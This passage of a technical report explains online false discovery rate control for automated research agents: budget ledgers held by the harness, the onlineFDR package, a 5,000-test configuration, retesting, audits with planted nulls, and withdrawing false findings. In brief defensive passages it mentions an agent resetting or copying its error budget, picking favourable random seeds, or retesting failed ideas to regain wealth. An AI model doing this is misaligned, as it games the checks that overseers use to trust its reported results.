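The balance must be stored outside the agent, in a record that only the harness can write to, because an agent that can reset or duplicate its balance has no real limit. If ten copies of an agent each carried a starting wealth of 0.025, they would have 0.25 between them. Restoring an agent from yesterday's backup would return the wealth it used today.

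These rules cover the common cases:

| Event | What the account does |
|---|---|
| A machine fails before any score exists | Keeps the reservation, and the harness repeats the identical package |
| The software restarts after storing a result | Returns the stored result without counting it again |
| The agent abandons a test, or no result arrives by the deadline | Keeps the charge and records a failure |
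| Two agents submit the same package | Gives the second agent the first decision |
| The agent changes anything after seeing a result | Requires a new reservation and new data |
| Someone copies an agent or restores it from a backup | Connects every copy to the same current balance |
| The code or data do not match their fingerprints | Suspends the test until a person records what happened |

Several of these rules come from PROMOTE, which identifies each update by the fingerprint of the trading rule, the time of the event and the version of the data. If the software repeats an update after a crash, it finds the stored entry and does not multiply the e-value again. Without this check, the software could count a winning bet twice. If that bet multiplies the money by 1.35, the second count could raise an e-value from 15 to just over 20, the threshold for a single test at 0.05. When a data provider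 corrects old prices, PROMOTE keeps the original entries and treats the corrected series as a new test.

*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) uses simulation to show why a changed candidate needs new data. In 100,000 simulated trials, no candidate truly met the required standard, so any pass was a false positive. A candidate frozen before its test data were opened passed 0.05% of the time. When the agent used the test data to choose the best of 64 variants and then judged it on the same data, the pass rate was 3.8%. Testing the chosen variant on new data brought the rate back to 0.06%.

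When code fails to run, Sargsyan's system treats it as having no result and asks the model for new code, up to a set number of times. Retrying is safe only before a score exists.

### Who may change the target

The agents should not be able to change the target, the starting wealth or which tests belong to the family. They can suggest which ideas deserve more of the budget, as long as the account fixes each share before the test data are opened. Benhamou and colleagues allow this but forbid changes once evidence starts to arrive.

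The project's owner should set the target error rate in advance. Lowering it during a run is safe because stricter levels still satisfy the original limit, but raising it is not. An owner who would raise the target from 5% to 10% after a disappointing month has effectively had a 10% target from the start. If a project needs a looser standard, the owner can open a new account for future tests and report both accounts.

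### The onlineFDR package

Designers can use onlineFDR, a free package for the statistical programming language R, instead of programming the formulas themselves. According to Bioconductor's *onlineFDR*, the user supplies a list of p-values in order, and the package returns each test's significance level and whether the result is a discovery. The package includes LOND, LORD, SAFFRON, ADDIS and alpha-spending. Its LONDstar, LORDstar and SAFFRONstar functions handle overlapping tests while controlling the marginal FDR. The setBound function adjusts the spending sequence to a known maximum number of tests.

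The list must contain every p-value, including the failures. The user can add new results and run the function again, and earlier decisions stay the same as long as the order does. However, LOND, LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS by default shuffle tests that have the same date, using a random seed that the user sets. Someone could try several seeds and keep the one that gives the most discoveries, so the harness should fix the seed or, better, record the exact order.

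Bioconductor's *Advanced usage of onlineFDR* gives a default starting wealth of a tenth of the target FDR for LORD but half for SAFFRON and ADDIS, so comparing the methods at their defaults is partly a comparison of these settings. The reference manual, R-universe's *Package 'onlineFDR'*, states that ADDIS does not generally control the FDR when p-values are positively dependent, as they can be when tests share a baseline.

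The package only does the calculations and cannot detect a missing p-value or stop an agent from promoting a failed change, so the harness has to call it and act on the results. *onlineFDR Parity Profile* describes a Python counterpart that suits a running agent better because it accepts one test at a time. However, the Python version does not yet include the functions for overlapping tests.

### A configuration for 5,000 tests a year

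Suppose several agents improve a question-answering program and can generate new questions with reliable answers. They screen their ideas on development data, then together run 5,000 formal tests a year, about 14 a day. The old and new versions typically disagree on a tenth of the questions, and the owner wants to detect gains of two percentage points.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
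| Family | All of the project's tests in one year | The winners all enter the same program, and one new account a year adds little permitted error |
| Error rate | Marginal FDR of 5% | The agents follow up their own discoveries, so the FDR proof for LORD++ may not apply |
| Procedure | LORD++ for overlapping tests | Successes may be rare, and some results are correlated |
| Starting wealth | 0.025 | LORD's default of 0.005 would make the levels before the first discovery five times lower |
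| Spending sequence | The standard one, rescaled to add up to one over 5,000 tests | The standard one uses only about 36% of the budget in that time, so rescaling makes the levels about 2.8 times higher |
| Cap | No level above the remaining wealth | The rescaled sequence leaves no margin for rounding |
| Batches | Ten changes, frozen together, with all ten levels set before the data are opened | Changes planned in advance can share questions |
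| Data | 4,000 new questions per batch | This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain at a level of 0.0007 |
| Test | The harness's permutation test, with at least 10 / level shuffles | With fewer than about 1 / level shuffles, no result could pass |
| Deadline | Two days, then the test counts as a failure | A lost run cannot hold up its batch |
| Control of settings | The owner only, once a year | Nobody can loosen the target after a bad month |

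Sharing questions within a batch cuts the number of questions needed each year from 20 million to 2 million. If two changes in a batch pass, their combination is a new change and needs its own test, because the two may not work together.

If one tested change in 40 is a real two-point improvement, there are 125 to find. The pipeline should find roughly 95 of them and make about four false discoveries. Testing every change at the 0.05 level would find 124 but make about 244 false discoveries. If none of the changes works, the chance of any false discovery during the year is at most 2.5%.

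An agent that needs to stop tests early can replace LORD++ with e-LORD. Guo compared rules for e-values on simulated runs of 500 tests in which 5% of the changes were real improvements. e-LORD found 89% of the improvements, e-LOND found 62%, and a rule that controls the FWER found 42%. The FDR was below 0.1% for all three.

The owner should also plan for a long initial run of tests without a discovery. After 1,000 such tests, the significance level is about 0.000003, and a batch of 4,000 questions gives only about a 29% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Increasing each batch to about 7,200 questions restores the chance to 80%.

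## Confirming promoted findings and withdrawing false ones

Even a pipeline that stays within its error budget promotes some useless changes. The configuration above for 5,000 tests a year would make roughly 100 discoveries, about four of them false, and its records would not show which. Retesting on fresh data exposes most of the false ones, but the pipeline then has to undo whatever it built on them.

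### Testing each discovery twice

In the earlier example with 100 real effects among 1,000 ideas, tests at level 0.05 with power 0.8 produced 125 discoveries, 45 of them false. Suppose the pipeline retests all 125 on fresh data at the same level and power. Of the 80 real effects, 64 pass again, along with about 2 of the 45 false discoveries. About 3% of the discoveries that pass both tests are false, compared with 36% after the first test.

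The retest passes 80% of the real effects and 5% of the useless ideas, so it divides the ratio of false to real discoveries by 16. If that ratio starts high, one retest is not enough. If 10 of 1,000 ideas have real effects, the first round finds 8 of them and about 50 false ones. After the retest, an average of 6.4 real and 2.5 false discoveries remain, so 28% of them are false.

A useless idea passes both tests with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the natural alternative is a single test at level 0.0025. The next table compares the two designs for the case with 100 real effects. One unit of data is the amount that gives a one-sided test at level 0.05 an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

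| Design | Units of data | Real effects found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |
| Retest at 0.05 with 1 unit each | 1,125 | 64 | 2 |
| Retest at 0.05 with 2 units each | 1,250 | 78 | 2 |
| One test at 0.0025 with 1 unit each | 1,000 | 37 | 2 |
| One test at 0.0025 with 1.6 units each | 1,620 | 64 | 2 |
| One test at 0.0025 with 2.05 units each | 2,050 | 78 | 2 |

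Retesting uses less data because most useless ideas drop out after one unit. Large retests are also worthwhile because there are few of them. Doubling their size takes 125 more units and retains 14 more real effects. When real effects are rare, the extra data can instead support a stricter significance level. With 10 real effects among 1,000 ideas, retests of two units at level 0.005 leave about 6.6 real discoveries and 0.25 false ones, so under 4% of discoveries are false.

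A real finding can fail a retest, especially a small one. In the design with one-unit retests, 16 of the 59 discoveries that fail are real. With two-unit retests, only 2 or 3 of the 45 that fail are real. The pipeline should therefore label a finding that fails a small retest as unconfirmed and keep it available for a larger retest.

The main drawback of retesting for an agent is delay. The agent can explore variants of an unconfirmed change while it waits, but the shared program should contain only confirmed changes. If nothing becomes permanent before the retest, the first round is only a screen, and only the retests need to draw on the error budget. About half of the retests succeed in the main example, so a rule such as LORD++ would receive frequent rewards and could keep its significance levels high.

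### Why measured gains shrink

A real improvement that passes a test usually looks smaller when it is measured again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a change adds 1 point of accuracy and the measurement has a standard error of 1 point. To pass a one-sided test at 0.05, the measured gain must be at least 1.64 points, so every passing measurement overstates the effect. The change passes 26% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases averages 2.25 points. On fresh data, the average is 1 point.

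The exaggeration is larger when power is low. At 80% power it averages 14%, the same as in Colquhoun's simulations. If the agent keeps the same amount of data but tests at a stricter online level, such as the 0.0003 typical of LORD++ between discoveries, the real effects that pass look 60% larger than they are.

An agent that trusts the first measurement will therefore make its retests too small. If it plans for a gain of 2.25 points, it will calculate that a retest with 1.2 times the original data has an 80% chance of success. The true chance is 29%, and reaching 80% would take 6.2 times the original data. The designer should size the retest for the smallest gain worth having. The pipeline should also report the gain measured in the retest, which is unbiased as long as the pipeline reports every retest. If it reports only the retests that passed, the reported gains will again be too high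 on average, though by less than before.

### Measuring a pipeline's real error rate

Retests check individual findings. To learn whether the whole pipeline meets its target, the owner needs cases where the right answer is known.

One method is to plant null hypotheses that are certain to be true. Researchers in proteomics, the study of proteins, do this to check software that identifies protein fragments in a sample. They add fragments from a foreign species to the list of possible matches, so any match to one of these must be false. This is called entrapment. *ProjDIA*, which describes one such program, estimates the false share as

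E × (1 + 1/r) / (T + E),

where E is the number of accepted planted entries, T is the number of other accepted entries, and r is the number of planted entries divided by the number of others. The factor 1 + 1/r allows for the false matches that nobody planted.

For an agent, the harness could disguise reruns of the current program as new candidates. If it added 200 of these to the 1,000 ideas in the first example, about 10 would pass at level 0.05, alongside the usual 125 discoveries. Since r is 0.2, the correction factor is 6, and the estimated false share is 10 × 6 / 135 = 44%. This is slightly above the true share of 41% because the estimate treats all 1,000 ideas as useless, when 900 are. Dividing 10 by 135 without the correction gives 7%, which would make a very poor pipeline look close to a 5% target.

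*Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) examined three common ways of checking error control in proteomics and found that one was invalid, one gave only a lower bound on the error rate, and one was valid but had low power. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* explains that a lower bound above the target exposes a serious failure, but one below it doesn't show that errors are controlled.

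Planted nulls also show how far the p-values are from valid. Robertson and colleagues note that if useless changes pass up to 1 + ε times as often as they should at every significance level, the FDR guarantee weakens by the same factor. With a 40% excess, a procedure run at a 5% target guarantees only 7%. Checking this at strict levels requires many planted nulls, because 10,000 nulls with valid p-values produce only about three passes when tested at 0.0003.

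Planted nulls cannot reveal the errors that come from choosing an analysis or learning the quirks of an evaluation set, because a rerun of the current program has not been through the agent's search. To detect these errors, the owner can permute the outcomes, as Gunsilius and colleagues and the POPPER team did, and let the agent work as usual. Every discovery is then false, so with the FDR controlled at 5%, at most 5% of such runs should contain one. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a discovery. Permuted runs also provide little evidence about a run with many real effects, where discoveries raise the later test levels.

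The third method is an audit set, data that the agent never sees and no promotion decision uses. The owner retests a random sample of promoted findings on it. The checks on fresh examples in the PACE and REUSE experiments were audits of this kind.

An audit needs about 170 findings to distinguish a 5% false share from a 10% one, even if it judges every finding correctly. The owner raises the alarm if 14 or more are false, which happens 4.7% of the time when the true share is 5% and 81% of the time when it is 10%. The pipeline with 100 discoveries a year would take almost two years to produce that many findings. Distinguishing 5% from 15% takes only about 50 findings, so a yearly audit can still catch a failure that large.

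An audit has to cover many more findings when its tests are imperfect. If each test uses level 0.05 and power 0.8, 20% of the real findings are expected to fail too. The expected share of failures overall is 23.75% when 5% of the findings are false and 27.5% when 10% are. Telling these two cases apart takes about 820 findings, and the owner has to know the power accurately. Raising the power to 99% takes 2.6 times as much data per test but brings the number of findings needed back to around 200.

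An audit covers only promoted findings, so it can't count the improvements the agent missed. It also can't distinguish a tiny real gain from no gain. If the audit set has the same wrong labels as the evaluation set, or comes from the same unrepresentative source, a false finding will pass both. The owner should replace the audit examples after each audit whose results the agent can see, to avoid adaptive dependence.

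### False discoveries in automated audits of AI models

Developers increasingly use AI agents to look for unwanted behavior in other AI models. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these agents report patterns that do not exist. For example, an agent might report that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. Establishing such a pattern takes repeated queries, because one or two examples can only suggest it.

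Madras and colleagues tried five existing ways of searching for patterns, such as asking the model about itself or letting an investigator agent keep a research log. None used statistical tests. The five tasks covered recipe length, hedging in text, and three properties of generated images: the color of cats, the handedness of people and the symmetry of patterns. To check a reported pattern, they sent 100 new queries. Averaged over the tasks, the share of discoveries that were false ranged from roughly 40% to 95%, depending on the method. The best single result was 8%, for an agent based on a Claude model.

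The first remedy was a two-stage design in which the agent uses half its queries to search for patterns and the other half to test each proposed pattern on new outputs. e-BH then selects the discoveries with a target FDR of 10%. This lowered the FDR to around the target on average, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries.

Part of the loss comes from e-BH itself, which needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the designer allows for 100 and the agent tests 25, every threshold is four times higher than necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. Normally this would break the guarantee, since the agent could stop adding hypotheses at the moment when a lucky one passes. DISCO limits the opportunity in two ways:

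- When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only which broad range each e-value falls in, never the outputs of the model under audit.
- Testing of a hypothesis ends after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50.

A useless hypothesis can still reach 50. The chance of this averaged about 3% over the experiments, so Madras and colleagues expect the guarantee to hold about 97% of the time.

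| Method, target FDR 10% | True patterns per run, text | True patterns per run, images | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% or less |
| Similar method with a fixed maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% or less |
| Best older method with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2% for text, 10% for images |
| Separate test of each hypothesis, no correction | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% |

The method in the last row tests each hypothesis at a fixed error rate, without correcting for the number of hypotheses. It did about as well as DISCO and also produced few false discoveries, which complicates the case for FDR control. But it failed in simulations where true patterns were rare, so the correction seems to matter most when the agent's guesses are poor. DISCO had no clear advantage on the symmetry task, where every method that controlled the FDR found about one true pattern or fewer.

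The guarantee holds only if the model does not change or remember earlier queries, and it does not cover reusing data or revising a hypothesis after seeing results. A pattern may hold only for the way the agent wrote its prompts, and the 100 new queries may not reveal this. Even with e-BH added, one older method had an estimated FDR of 29% on the handedness task, perhaps because some of its hypotheses were too vague to test properly. For a safety audit, the larger limitation may be that a low FDR does not rule out dangerous behavior the agent never tested.

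### How a false finding spreads

In medicine, retracted findings can continue to affect reviews and guidelines when nobody tracks which conclusions depend on them. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced the citations of 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' data. They recalculated 3,902 combined results without the retracted trials. This changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the results and its statistical significance in 16%. Results that combined few studies changed most often. Evidence from 68 badly distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

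An agent's later experiments can build on a false finding in two ways. Some only include the resulting change in the code they run. If the champion program contains a useless line of code when the agent tests a new optimizer, both versions contain the line, so the comparison is still fair. Other experiments assume the finding is true. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that shorter training examples improve accuracy, then attributes two later results to their shorter examples. If the original finding is withdrawn, those explanations have to be withdrawn too, even if every later test was valid.

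The risk of relying on a false finding grows quickly with the number of findings a conclusion depends on. If a conclusion needs ten findings to be true, and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false.

### Keeping a record of what depends on what

The test ledger lists experiments, but withdrawing a finding also requires a dependency record, which links each claim to the evidence it needs. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built around such a record. The system stores problems, gaps in earlier work, hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims as nodes in a graph. When an inspector flags a weak node, the system removes the nodes that depend on it, repairs the weak node and regenerates the removed ones in order. If the repair leaves more weak nodes than before or breaks a valid chain, the system returns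 to an earlier version.

The share of supported claims was 38%, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Most claims in the finished papers lacked adequate support, so a claim that passes the inspector may still be wrong.

Removing everything downstream of a withdrawn result can also remove too much, because a claim may have enough other evidence to stand. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026; a different system from Karpathy's) handles this with support sets, which are alternative groups of evidence for a claim. If a claim can rest on experiments A and B together or on experiment C alone, it survives the loss of A but not the loss of both A and C. The record can also list premises that the claim needs in every case. The software applies a withdrawal to a private copy of the record, updates every affected claim, decision and sentence, and then saves all the changes or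 none.

With a complete record, this worked perfectly on simulated projects. But when Kumar and colleagues deleted 5% of the links, 17% of the statements that should have been withdrawn stayed in place. Adding 10% false links left 23% in place, because a false link can look like alternative support. Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial graphs. The team also tested the system on 13 real corrections to scientific software, but wrote the links for them by hand. Nobody has yet measured how well agents record their own dependencies.

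The harness can record many links automatically, such as which program served as the baseline. The agent has to declare the assumptions behind its reasoning, and those links are the most likely to be missing. *CausalSmith* (2026), which produces computer-checked results in causal inference, has an easier task because formal statements make their dependencies explicit. A typical result has about 100 statements, and when one changes, the pipeline marks those that depend on it as unreviewed and checks them again.

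A pipeline that improves a program could withdraw a finding in five steps:

1. The harness adds a withdrawal to the ledger and leaves the original entry unchanged.
2. It lists everything that depends on the finding, directly or through other findings.
3. It keeps the claims that still have a complete support set and suspends the rest.
4. It removes the change from the current program and compares the two versions on fresh data, in case a later improvement needed it.
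5. The agent retests any suspended claim that still matters, and the harness charges each retest as a new test.

### Which decisions an online procedure can revise

The online procedures described so far never change a decision. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, allow a hypothesis that was not rejected at first to become a discovery later, but they don't allow a discovery to be withdrawn. They argue that failing to reject a hypothesis normally leads to no action, so that decision is easy to revise, while reversing a discovery means undoing work.

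Their online version of Benjamini-Hochberg gives each test a fixed share γ(i) of the target α. After every test, it finds the largest number k for which at least k of the tests so far satisfy

p_i ≤ k × α × γ(i),

and accepts all the tests that do. Suppose the target is 0.05 and ten planned tests have equal shares, so that α × γ(i) is 0.005. The first four p-values are 0.009, 0.30, 0.004 and 0.013. Nothing passes after two tests. The third passes at 0.005, and since two p-values are now at or below 0.010, the first test becomes a discovery too. After the fourth test, three p-values are at or below 0.015, so all three are discoveries. LOND with the same shares would find only the third.

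Because the shares are fixed, new tests can only raise k, so this version never takes back a discovery as the batch version can.

The online Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure keeps the FDR at or below α at any fixed time if the p-values are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence. If the agent chooses when to stop based on its results, the bound rises to α × (1 + log(1/α)), or about 20% for a 5% target. Fischer and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be tightened in general. Their online e-BH procedure, which uses e-values, keeps the FDR at or below α at every stopping time under any dependence, and it always makes at least as many discoveries as e-LOND. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* has since strengthened online e-BH.

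When an agent makes a late discovery, the change has outperformed an old version of the program, so the pipeline has to test it against the current version before merging it.

*Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) presents a method in which the designer gives each decision a deadline, after which it is final. If every deadline is immediate, the method becomes LOND, and if decisions stay open indefinitely, it becomes Benjamini-Hochberg. A natural deadline for an agent is just before another experiment starts to depend on the result.

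### Whether withdrawals break the guarantee

Withdrawing findings can raise the share of discoveries that are false, even though it never adds a false one, because it reduces the total. If an agent has 100 discoveries, five of them false, and withdraws 50 real ones because they are uninteresting, the false share doubles to 10%. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) warns that discarding results after seeing them invalidates the ordinary guarantee, which covers only the set that the method returned.

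How a withdrawal affects the share of false discoveries depends on the reason for it. If V of R discoveries are false and the pipeline withdraws w of the false ones, the new share is (V − w)/(R − w), which is never larger than V/R. Retests on fresh data come close to withdrawing only false discoveries, because they remove a much larger proportion of the false ones than of the real ones. For a formal guarantee on the confirmed set, the pipeline can run its online procedure on the retests.

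E-values offer another solution. Fischer and colleagues prove that the FDR stays at or below α for any set of findings, however the agent picks it, if every finding in the set has an e-value of at least

1 / (α × γ(i) × number of findings in the set).

With a 5% target and 1,000 tests with equal shares, a finding in a set of 50 needs an e-value of 400. If the pipeline withdraws ten, each of the remaining 40 needs an e-value of 500. The FDR guarantee no longer covers any that fall short, and removing them raises the threshold again. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends this freedom to batch methods in general and shows that a researcher can even switch from the FDR to the FWER after seeing the data.

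When the pipeline withdraws a discovery, it does not have to take back the alpha-wealth that the discovery earned, which the agent may already have spent. The proofs for alpha-investing and LORD allow for false discoveries earning the same reward as real ones, and their guarantees cover every discovery made during the run. Taking the reward back would be stricter than the guarantees require and would lower the power of later tests.

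Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, work out what happens when the truth about past tests becomes known. Their rule keeps

(sum of the levels of all tests not confirmed as real effects) / max(R, 1) ≤ α.

When feedback confirms a real effect, the test's level returns to the budget, since that test could not have produced a false discovery. When feedback exposes a false discovery, the test's level still counts against the budget, but the discovery remains in R and keeps its reward. In a variant for p-values with more complicated dependence, only discoveries confirmed to be false earn rewards.

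The refund would help a typical research agent only a little. In the LORD++ example with a discovery every 35 tests, every test level was about 0.003 or lower, so confirming all 20 discoveries in a 700-test run would return less than 0.06, about the reward for one new discovery. The method gains more when real effects are common or when feedback also reveals real effects that the tests missed. It assumes correct feedback, but a retest at level 0.05 sometimes confirms a useless change.

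An agent that has run out of wealth might try to earn some back by retesting hypotheses that failed earlier. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out that the new results would depend strongly on the old ones, so controlling false discoveries could require extra assumptions, additional data or a separate holdout set.
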